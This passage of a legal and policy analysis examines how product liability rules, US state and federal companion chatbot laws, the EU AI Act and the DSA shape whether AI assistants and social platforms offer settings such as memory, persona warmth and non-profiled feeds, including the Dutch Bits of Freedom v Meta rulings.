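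OpenAI's defences so far rely on what users did and what the company could know. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in the Raine case, the company said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This second argument is easier to make if the assistant doesn't retain information between conversations than if it has stored months of them.

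### Warnings instead of safer models

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined how liability rules affect the design of language models in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They doubt that Section 230 will protect most chatbot output, because the model generates new content. User input can change the analysis slightly, since a service whose model reuses parts of a user's examples behaves more like a platform that passes on its users' words.

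Henderson and colleagues use the example of a false accusation to show how a request can shift responsibility. If a user asks a chatbot what crimes Brian Lee has committed and it invents a robbery, the system has made a false factual claim. If the user asks for a story about a robber called Brian Lee, the user knows it is fiction. If the user then passes the story on as fact, the user may be liable, but Henderson and colleagues think the AI company should not be. They find it harder to classify a request for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. A standing instruction to "support whatever I say" would produce many such cases, and the user might have forgotten writing it.

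The same logic applies to people who work hard to misuse a system. Henderson and colleagues think the case for holding a third party liable may be stronger the more that party modifies the system, through elaborate prompts or further training. Under a negligence rule, though, a victim could still argue that the developer should have taken reasonable precautions against such manipulation.

Negligence liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Henderson and colleagues warn that companies may respond to this standard with more boilerplate instead of more accurate or safer models. A company could then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on a system that came with so many warnings. This would be bad for users who want a better product, but it also weakens view one, because the cheapest response to a failure-to-warn lawsuit is usually to add a warning and keep the feature.

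The warning may protect the company against some claims but not others. In defamation cases, Henderson and colleagues expect a general disclaimer to fail except in very specific circumstances, because many users dismiss such notices. One of the researchers had seen only a single line in small type after months on a paid account. For product claims, the judge in *Garcia* noted that a plaintiff who never read a warning label cannot win by arguing that the label was inadequate. An unread warning may therefore defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but it does not affect a claim about the design itself.

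Henderson and colleagues also identify a problem like Prodigy's. A developer that pays people to correct its model's harmful answers reduces the harm, but may lose Section 230 protection by shaping the content. The corrections could also show that it knew what the model was capable of. Similarly, a company that builds a switch called "reduce emotional dependence" would find it hard to deny later that it knew of the risk. But the switch is also evidence of reasonable care, which gives the company some incentive to offer it.

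Henderson and colleagues want courts to ask whether a developer followed standard practices for reducing the risk, with a safe harbour for those that did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Either scheme could make flexible tools cheaper to offer, because a provider would know in advance what care the law requires.

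### The EU's rules on defective products and digital contracts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, even when it runs on the provider's own servers. This settles for the EU a question that OpenAI is disputing in California. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so as of early December no court has applied it. An older assistant could also be covered if an update substantially changes it. The directive does not treat pure information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a harmful chatbot answer is more like a software malfunction or more like harmful content in a book.

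Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, as well as its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The preamble states that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of children, and that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

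This is less generous to providers than *Scarangella*. If the novelist were in France and turned off her break reminders after reading a clear notice, a court would still ask whether the assistant was safe enough without them. The court would consider her decision among the circumstances, and could reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the harm. But the provider could not rely on a contract term waiving her claim. If the user were a teenager and any child could find the off switch, turning off the reminders would be part of the product's foreseeable use, so the provider would have to defend the product's safety with them off.

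The directive shifts liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. A company that downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and sells the result could therefore become the manufacturer of the new version. A user could not become a manufacturer by choosing a level in ChatGPT's warmth menu, because OpenAI built the levels, runs the system and can assess each level in advance. In Europe, the provider therefore stays responsible for ordinary settings, even when users choose them.

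European contract law gives the customer's agreement more weight. The Digital Content Directive (2019/770) covers digital services that consumers pay for and many that they receive in exchange for personal data. A service must have the features and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Article 8(5) lets a provider fall short of that standard in a particular respect if, when the contract is made, the provider has "specifically informed" the consumer of the departure and the consumer has "expressly and separately" accepted it. A separate tick box can satisfy the acceptance requirement, but a sentence deep in the terms and conditions does not.

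Suppose consumers have come to expect assistants to save their chats, and a small company sells one that never does. Under Article 8(5), it should tell each customer this and get their separate consent. A rival that saves chats by default but lets users turn this off already meets the expected standard, so it arguably doesn't need that consent. In this example, the product without the setting requires more disclosure. However, the directive doesn't specify how to treat a setting that the customer changes months after signing up. It governs remedies such as repair, a lower price or cancellation, so consent under Article 8(5) would not defeat a claim for personal injury under the Product Liability Directive.

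### Which settings shift responsibility to the user

For a given kind of harm, a provider's expected liability per user is roughly

*L* = *p* × *r* × *H*

where *p* is the probability that the user suffers the harm, *r* the probability that the provider then has to pay, and *H* the amount. The change in *L* is part of the surcharge *S*. A user's choice can lower *r* while raising *p*. If turning off break reminders made a harm one and a half times as likely, but an adult's informed decision halved the chance that the provider would pay, *L* would fall to 75% of its earlier level (1.5 × 0.5). If a teenager's decision left *r* unchanged, *L* would rise to 150%. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of defending a lawsuit that the provider wins.

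Controls for headings, lists and emoji barely affect *p*, so they hardly matter here. Filters and parental controls probably reduce liability, because they lower *p* and address the complaint in *Garcia* that users had no way to exclude content. But if a filter fails, a plaintiff can allege that as a new defect.

At least in the United States, custom instructions shift some responsibility to the person who wrote them, for the same reason that the user is responsible for passing off the Brian Lee story as fact. The shift is strongest when an adult makes a specific request and weakest when the system applies a vague preference to a situation the user never had in mind. A setting that relaxes content limits, such as the adult mode OpenAI planned for ChatGPT, could also shift responsibility to informed adults, but the provider would then have to defend its age check as well as the content.

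The provider's liability for a warmth control depends heavily on the default setting. New York courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, and they consider whether a safer design was available. A "Less" setting shows that a less warm assistant was available and costs almost nothing to supply. If the warmest version is the default, a plaintiff can ask why the provider didn't start users on a cooler one. If the default is neutral and an adult chooses "More", the provider can at least argue that the user made an informed decision. Liability therefore gives providers more reason to make the safer version the default than to withhold the choice.

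Memory is the setting most likely to give a provider more to defend in court. The system decides what to keep and use, so memory is more like TikTok's feed than its search box. Memory also makes a user's troubles easier for the provider to foresee. A provider might reduce harm by using stored context to recognise a crisis, as OpenAI does in rare cases, but a jury could then ask why the system missed a particular crisis.

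All of this assumes the provider can tell adults from children. If it can't, it may withhold a risky option from everyone, or offer it only to users who prove their age. View one predicts the same result, but here the cause would be fear of a design claim, not a disclosure duty.

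## When a feature puts an assistant under stricter rules

Companion chatbot laws can apply as soon as a provider releases a feature, whereas a design claim arises only after a product has allegedly harmed someone. How much these laws discourage providers from offering steerability depends on which features bring an assistant under the legal definition of a companion chatbot, and on whether an assistant could realistically stay outside that definition.

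*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorted the companion bills of early 2026 into three groups by how they define a chatbot. A capability definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a behaviour definition on what it actually does, and an intent definition on what the developer designed or marketed it for. The models for the three were, respectively, California's SB 243, New York's companion law and the GUARD Act, a federal bill.

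### The three definitions

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), as enacted, covers AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" as ways of meeting those needs. The developer's purpose matters only for the exclusions.

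New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

1. "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences", in order to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
2. "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions"
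3. "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user"

The statute joins the three with "and", so a system that does only two of them is not a companion.

The GUARD Act no longer belongs with the intent-based definitions, where Gluck and Fryc put it. As introduced in October 2025, it covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced those words in spring 2026. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) treats a chatbot as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two conditions. Either it persistently suggests affection for the user or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures", or it has at least one lasting persona and presents itself as sentient, as a fictional character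 or as a "social entity". Several of the state bills that Gluck and Fryc list, including ones in Oklahoma and Missouri, still use intent definitions.

| | California | New York | GUARD Act, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; game bots that keep to the game; some smart speakers | Bots used solely for customer service or internal work; systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help | Bots that can respond only within a narrow purpose |
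| Main duties | Published suicide and self-harm protocol; notice that the bot is not human, if users might be misled; warning that it may not suit some minors; break reminders and sexual content limits for known minors; annual reports from July 2027 | Suicide and self-harm protocol; regular notices that the bot is not human | User accounts; age verification; no access for minors |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Up to $250,000 per violation |

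The New York duties and penalties come from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). A company that ignored the law for a year could owe nearly $5.5 million (365 days at $15,000 a day). The GUARD Act would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but this duty would apply to every public chatbot, so it adds nothing to the surcharge *S* on any feature.

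### Adding one feature at a time

Suppose a company offers the public a free assistant that answers questions on any subject. The assistant has a neutral tone and forgets each conversation when it ends. The company then gives the assistant a warm persona, then memory, and finally has it ask users unprompted questions.

Lawyers could already disagree about whether California's law covers the plain version. The law firm ZwillGen's blog post *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) presumes that SB 243 covers most general-purpose language models, because a user can prompt them to act human and they can hold a conversation of several turns. On a narrower reading, a relationship "across multiple interactions" requires something to carry over from one conversation to the next. The statute's rule on reminders gives this reading some support. It describes interactions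 that continue for three hours or more, so an interaction seems to be a whole conversation and not a single turn. But the statute mentions such a relationship after the word "including", which usually introduces examples. If it does here, a chatbot could meet someone's social needs without any memory. New York's law does not cover the plain version, which by design does none of the three things the law lists.

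The warm persona doesn't change the result under either law. It is an anthropomorphic feature, but on the narrower reading of California's SB 243 the assistant still lacks a lasting relationship with the user, and warmth is not one of the three behaviours in New York's law. If SB 243 already applies, the persona may affect the duty to give a general notice that the chatbot isn't human. The law requires that notice only when a reasonable person would be misled, which becomes more likely as the assistant sounds more human.

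With memory, the assistant can continue on Thursday a conversation about a divorce that began on Monday, so in California it counts as a companion on either reading. In New York, it now meets the first condition and probably the third, but not the second, because it still asks no unprompted questions about feelings.

In the last step, the assistant opens Thursday's chat with "How are you feeling about the divorce?", which meets New York's remaining condition. "Did your lawyer call back?" might not meet it, because that question is personal but not emotion-based. Even if the assistant shows all three behaviours, the company could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant primarily for research or efficiency. That argument would be easier to make for a coding tool than for an app that asks about a divorce.

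| Version of the assistant | California, narrower reading | California, ZwillGen's reading | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Yes | No |
| With a warm persona | No | Yes | No |
| With memory too | Yes | Yes | No |
| With unprompted questions about feelings too | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exclusion applies |

In New York, memory would have changed the result if the company had added it after the questions about feelings. Adding memory there brings all the legal duties of a companion to an assistant that already asks such questions, but almost no new duties to one that never does. A company can therefore keep memory and every tone setting and still stay outside the law if it gives up the questions. It might even be able to let users request them. If someone writes "ask me every evening how I'm feeling" in their custom instructions, the question is arguably no longer unsolicited,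 though a court might disagree.

The GUARD Act would produce different results again, because its definition does not mention memory. It does cover personas, which makes it the most direct threat of the three to steerability. ChatGPT's Professional or Cynical style probably isn't a "fictional character", but a menu that also offered one romantic character might make the whole assistant count as a companion, since a single persona is enough. The provider would then have to freeze existing accounts when the law took effect and restore only those whose users proved they were adults. It could avoid this by moving the character into a separate app.

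In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, the criminologist Hinduja (2026) argues that the new wording still covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He says that a system becomes a companion as soon as a teenager types that she had a bad day, and that any assistant with a name presents a consistent character. This gives too little weight to two other requirements. The assistant must simulate a relationship or emotional interaction, and under the persona condition it must also hold itself out as a sentient, fictional or social entity. But "social entity" is vague, and Hinduja may be right about some assistants. When he wrote in August, the bill had been on the Senate calendar since 11 May, and a House version still used the original, broader language.

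### Products close to the line

Companion status can discourage a feature only if the product would otherwise fall outside the definition. If ChatGPT and Gemini are already companion chatbots, as the California Assembly committee's staff thought possible, adding another persona or a better memory would not raise what their providers pay for the crisis protocol and the reports. Like the cost of the control that Article 27 of the DSA requires, the cost of companion status rises once, when the rule first applies, and not with each added feature.

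Makers of narrower products face greater pressure. California excludes stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. A manufacturer may therefore lose the exclusion by giving its speaker a lasting memory or a more emotionally engaging personality.

Crowell & Moring give the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. Its main job is booking rooms, which probably counts as customer service. But a friendly personality and a memory for returning guests could amount to meeting guests' social needs, and California's exclusion covers only bots used solely for the listed purposes. A hotel gains little from a friendly chatbot and has no experience in responding to suicidal guests, so removing the personality might be its cheapest choice. View one is plausible here. The guest would lose personalisation,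 but not necessarily control, because the hotel chose the personality.

Under New York's law, a concierge assistant could remember its guests and remain exempt, as long as it didn't ask how they were feeling. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed a later bill that reused SB 243's definition, which it considered too broad, and recommended New York's instead.

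### The laws of 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum has raised its count of this year's chatbot bills to nearly 126 in 37 states (*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Oregon and Washington enacted companion chatbot laws in March that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes Oregon's definition as based on behaviour, like New York's, and Washington's as based on capability, like California's. In February, Gluck and Fryc had listed Washington's bill under the New York model. A company that planned its features around that version could have ended up covered by the final law. Leaving out a feature to avoid a definition is therefore risky while legislatures are still revising them.

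Oregon and Washington also regulate how companions interact with minors. Washington restricts excessive praise, imitation of romantic relationships, and prompts to come back for emotional support. Oregon bars output that simulates emotional dependence. If a 15-year-old in Seattle could set a companion's warmth to "More", its replies might count as excessive praise, which the law does not define. The provider could lock the control only for minors. They would lose some steerability because of a rule on conduct, not a disclosure duty.

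Other states have left companionship out of the definition. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation. The laws in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick. In these four states, a public chatbot's legal status is the same with or without a memory or a persona, so the definition gives providers no reason to remove either. The duties themselves still create some pressure towards a fixed design, because all these laws bar certain human-like behaviours towards minors.

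The broad laws also reduce the pressure to leave out features that trigger stricter rules in other states. Eichen and Leong find that the state laws share a basic structure, typically a notice that the chatbot is an AI and controls for expressions of self-harm. A national provider that has already built both for Nebraska has less to add if a new feature makes its assistant count as a companion under California law. The feature would still create a new risk of lawsuits, because users can sue under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation in California and Oregon.

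Whether a law covers a chatbot may depend more on where the chatbot is offered than on what it can do. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six similar bills in March, including those in Colorado and Idaho, and found that five exempted chatbots inside another service. According to the article, this could spare companies such as Meta and Google, and Google had publicly supported three of the bills. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, also reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted. Legislators may have amended the bills since March. Under such an exemption, a company could avoid the law by putting its chatbot inside a larger product, while keeping all of the chatbot's personas and memory.

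### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a different sort of status trigger. It puts most duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider, with the full duties, in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
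- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Those duties include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The AI Omnibus has postponed most of them.

Ordinary user settings almost never put an assistant under stricter rules. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a user who sets ChatGPT to Professional doesn't change its purpose. A setting also isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in its original assessment. Providers of high-risk systems therefore have a reason to document their options before release, since users can then choose among them without requiring a new assessment.

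A text box for custom instructions could turn a general assistant into a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency uses one to make the assistant rank job applicants, the agency has arguably changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, although it must normally give the agency information and technical help. It doesn't have to do even that if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use therefore protects the developer at least as well as removing the text box would. The developer of a general assistant can't avoid California's SB 243 this way because, as ZwillGen point out, the law's test does not depend on what the system is for.

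### Have developers removed features to avoid companion status?

The evidence that companies cut features to stay outside a definition consists of advice and predictions. Crowell & Moring suggests that companies consider limiting a chatbot's functions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that opposes the GUARD Act, predicts that the bill's penalties may lead small developers to block younger users, "disable conversational features" or never build certain tools. Neither names a developer that has cut features because of a companion definition.

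In November 2025, Character.AI began removing open-ended chat for users under 18 in the United States, and it later extended the removal to other countries. New York's law took effect the same month, and California's followed in January. The company's head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, gave a reason other than these laws in ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*: "We believe it is the right thing to do."

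Companies rarely admit to acting out of legal caution, so Demir's explanation doesn't rule out that motive. But the change could not have taken Character.AI outside either definition. Adults could still talk to its characters, and neither law required the company to exclude minors. At most, the change would have reduced the number of users covered by California's extra duties for minors. The company was also defending *Garcia* and similar lawsuits, which are a more obvious reason to stop teenagers from using the feature.

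### When deterrence is the aim

Supporters of these laws can accept that they discourage some features and argue that they should. The GUARD Act's findings state that companions can manipulate emotions in ways that exploit minors' vulnerabilities. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) describes the bill as a ban on providing companions to minors. One of its cosponsors cites cases of self-harm among young people in *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). A New York bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate), is even more direct and would stop companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

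The privacy group EPIC (2026) applies this reasoning to adults as well as children. Its model bill would reduce chatbots' ability to use "dangerous and manipulative companion-like features" by restricting the use of personal data. A developer that responded by cutting back its chatbot's memory would be doing what EPIC intended.

Some evidence suggests that the laws target the right features. Hinduja thinks the danger in Adam Raine's exchanges with ChatGPT came from long, emotionally attuned conversations that carried memories forward. In a national study he and Justin Patchin published in 2026, nearly half of teenage chatbot users reported at least one harmful experience, ranging from misinformation to encouragement of self-harm. The figure does not separate chatbots with memory or a warm persona from those without, so it cannot show how much harm removing either feature would prevent.

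Deterring developers from offering a feature is harder to defend when the definition also covers its harmless uses. Under California's capability test, memory that a diabetic relies on for recipes counts as much towards a lasting relationship as memory that encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking. EFF gives the example of a deployed military parent who sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a younger child and would face the GUARD Act's age checks.

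Hinduja proposes a narrower definition that would consider choices such as persistent memory and characters presented as friends or partners. He would also require companion products to provide easily accessible controls to turn off memory and personalisation for accounts likely to belong to minors. That would address the risk by giving users another setting, as SB 1119 does for parents in California.

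## How online platforms responded to duties on options and explanations

Hinduja proposes requiring companion products to offer memory controls. Under such a rule, each developer would still decide where to put the controls and what users lose by using them. Social media companies have been making such decisions under the DSA since the summer of 2023. Their feeds differ from chat assistants, mainly because advertising funds them, but no AI developer has been subject to comparable duties for as long.

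### What the platforms built first

Users of Facebook and Instagram can choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Instagram launched its chronological feed in March 2022 and Facebook followed that July, more than a year before Article 38 of the DSA applied to them. *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, which the German civil rights group GFF filed in April 2025 with Bits of Freedom, EDRi and the design firm Convocation Research + Design, calls these feeds most likely a reaction to Article 38. The dates make that doubtful. Meta may have acted in anticipation, since legislators were already negotiating the DSA by then, but it may also have been responding to user complaints.

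The complainants examined both apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. The only change they found in Facebook's version between the last two examinations was that Meta had moved the box labelled "Feeds" from the bottom of a menu page to the top.

Reviglio and Fabbri found in late 2024 that the companies put more effort into explaining their recommendations than into controls, though TikTok's explanations were more general than Meta's. Even the buttons for giving feedback, such as "not interested", were often hard to find, were sometimes available in the app but not on the website, and had unclear effects. Reviglio and Fabbri call the result "transparency washing".

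TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations, although the DSA does not require it. A reset discards what the system has inferred about a user, but the system then starts inferring again, so the user gains little lasting control.

Newer controls allow finer adjustments. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders for how often a user sees certain topics, and in December Instagram began letting people view and edit the interests it had inferred from their use of Reels, its short-video feature. Instagram launched this first in the United States. On view one, the reason is the legal work a European launch involves. But American companies often test features at home first, and a staggered launch alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

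The DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, which might have exposed weak controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of these audits, found the reports on Facebook and Instagram nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ. The auditors also overlooked how people experience the controls, including whether they understand them and notice any change in what they see, so a control that does little for users can apparently still pass.

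### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

The April 2025 complaint went to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because Meta has its European base there. Then the Dutch government fell, and new elections were due on 29 October. *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) reports Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom's explanation that the group could not wait for Brussels. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom began summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, in Amsterdam.

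Bits of Freedom complained that Meta hid the feed without profiling behind a logo, that people who used it lost direct access to features such as private messages, and that the app went back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened it. It repeated these complaints in its statement on the ruling (Bits of Freedom (2025)).

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025. For the first complaint, it examined the apps screen by screen. The table is based on the summary in CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

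| Screen | How users reached the version without profiling | Accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page on iPhone and web | A direct switch | Yes |
| Instagram comments | A direct switch | Yes |
| Instagram home page on Android, and Reels on all devices | A switch behind the logo or a label, or one that appeared only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home page | Through a menu, away from the feed | No |
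| Facebook comments | A direct switch from "most relevant" to "latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No such version; Meta pointed to a search page | No |

The resets affected even the screens that passed. The court reasoned that a user who deliberately chooses a feed without profiling does not plausibly want to undo that choice by moving from the home page to Reels. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court held that making people choose "again and again" does not fit the wording of Article 27(3), the DSA's rule on switching between options. It added that repeated choosing "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy, which made the reset a prohibited dark pattern under Article 25.

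The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choice persist and to add an accessible switch to the screens that lacked one. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

Bits of Freedom had also asked for labels such as "Profiled" on the relevant screens, and for further disclosures about how the feeds work. The court refused both requests in this fast-track procedure, so Meta had to rebuild its controls but not explain them any better. The dispute was over the duty to offer a choice and the rules on presenting it, so it provides little direct evidence about duties to explain.

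### How much work the change took

The case offers both a company's estimate of the work a duty would require and a later date on which that work was done, which is rare in this debate. Meta told the district court that the orders would require radical changes to its platforms and take "at least six to twelve months". It also argued that any measures should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away. Lawyers routinely make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other, so Fabbri goes too far in inferring from these two that Meta did not intend to comply at all.

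By late October the estimate had shrunk, and Meta asked the appeal court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of both systems and needed privacy and security checks, testing, and approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) found that a temporary fix suggested by Bits of Freedom would save little time and carry greater risks. But it suspended the orders only until 31 December, because Meta itself had mentioned a period of three months.

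Meta says it launched the changes on 6 January, 96 days after the ruling, though Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) dates the start to 1 January. About 4% of users were to wait until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. For most people, the work took half of Meta's lowest initial estimate. Counting the last 4%, it took almost five and a half months, so that estimate was not absurd.

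Meta's experience suggests that moving a switch next to the feed takes more work than it sounds when a company has to change two apps and their websites, on several kinds of device, and make one choice carry over between all of them. Much of that work was rebuilding finished products. A developer that stores the user's choice from the start would have far less to do, and most of the work is already done for a chat assistant that saves a tone setting.

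The ruling on persistence could still discourage platforms too small for Article 38 from offering options. On the court's reading of Article 27(3), a mid-sized platform that chooses to offer a chronological feed must also save the choice of each user who selects it, while a rival with a single ranking has no such duty. This adds to the surcharge *S* on a voluntary option, though probably not by much.

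### The appeal and the €10 million

According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta appealed but, one working day before the hearing, withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It kept its arguments about urgency and the deadline. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March 2026.

Bits of Freedom argued that the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make clear that another feed was available. The court disagreed because it considered the arrow a common enough symbol for a drop-down menu. Other companies may find this ruling useful because, in this court's view, an ordinary menu can satisfy the access rule.

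The appeal court did not rule on the loss of private messages in the version without profiling. The district court had found that Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on it, and the group did not properly challenge that finding on appeal. No Dutch court has therefore ruled on whether a platform may remove features from that version.

The appeal court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, the most Meta could owe if it disobeyed. Some writers have mistaken this ceiling for a fine that Meta has already incurred. Grech (2026), in *Every Government Has This Tool*, says that fines "have since climbed" to that sum for continued non-compliance. The daily penalty stayed at €100,000, so Meta would reach the new ceiling in 100 days instead of 50. The court considered the old ceiling too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances and how soon Meta would reach it. Bits of Freedom had asked for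 €100 million.

It is unclear whether Meta owes a penalty. If the penalty ran from 1 January until the launch on 6 January, Meta would owe around €500,000. It could owe much more if leaving 4% of users on the old version counts as a failure to comply fully. The Dutch government told parliament that any money would go to Bits of Freedom, not to the state, in an answer published in the official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen.

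Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that Meta seemed to be meeting all the orders by August 2026. The group was still discussing with the company whether it had met them on time. The group's own checks had been laborious because Meta often shows different users different versions of a screen to find out which works better. A tester who saw an old menu could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach.

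Meta told the appeal court that it will contest the breach in full proceedings, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA" (Sterling (2026), in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reopen the facts. That appeal was pending in late August. Fabbri expects that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version Meta offers in the rest of the EU.

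### The complaints in Ireland and Belgium

The complaint of April 2025 moved more slowly than the lawsuit. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, passed part of it to the European Commission, and on 5 May 2026 the regulator opened formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). They concern Article 27(3) and the ban on deceptive design, the same provisions the Amsterdam court relied on. *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* (Carolan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of Meta's global turnover, which would be far larger than the Dutch penalty.

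In July Meta asked a court to halt both inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). The complaint still appears to be undecided. The same month, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, including their highly personalised recommendations, breaches the DSA. That finding comes from a separate investigation into how Meta assessed and reduced risks to users' wellbeing, and does not settle whether the switch is accessible enough.

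EDRi's complaint about YouTube is at an earlier stage. EDRi has proposed that the Belgian regulator ask the Commission to examine the matter, and neither body seems to have announced a decision.

The main objection in the YouTube complaint is that users must pause their watch history to escape profiling. EDRi adds that the settings screens discourage this step. When someone creates an account, YouTube warns that going without the history will also affect tailored recommendations in other Google products. Someone who only wants an unprofiled home page may reasonably decide that this is too much to give up. EDRi suggests separating the watch history and profiling settings, adding a drop-down menu to the home page, and filling that page with videos that are popular among all users. None of this looks technically difficult for Google, which already has the viewing figures.

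### Political advertising in the EU

None of these companies responded to the DSA by dropping personalised feeds or the non-personalised alternative. Google and Meta did, however, stop selling political ads in the EU altogether in autumn 2025, as Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising took effect.

The regulation combines disclosure duties with limits on targeting. Publishers must label each political ad and disclose details such as who paid for it, how much they paid and which election it concerns. *Big techs threat to European speech* (2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, notes that advertisers may use people's personal data to target political ads online only with their explicit consent. The rules have applied since 10 October 2025.

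Google and Meta both blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty, but they stressed different parts of the law. When Google announced its decision in November 2024, it objected mainly to the definition of political advertising. It said the definition might cover ads on too many issues to identify reliably at scale, and that dependable data on local elections was lacking. These are mostly objections to disclosure, because a company has to recognise a political ad before it can label it. In July 2025, Meta put more weight on the targeting limits, which it said would make it harder for campaigns to reach their audiences and leave people with less relevant ads.

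The companies' practices before the regulation fit this difference. Both already ran public archives of political ads that named who paid for them, so neither objected to disclosure itself. Google had also limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and rough location several years earlier. The new targeting limits therefore restricted Google less than Meta, which makes it more plausible that the work and risk of classifying ads mattered a lot to Google.

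Canada offers a cleaner comparison because its law, which took effect in 2019, required large online platforms to keep a public registry of the political ads they carried but did not include the EU's consent rule for targeting. Google stopped accepting political ads before that year's federal election, while Facebook built the registry. So a disclosure duty can lead one company to withdraw a product, while another may decide the product is worth the work of complying.

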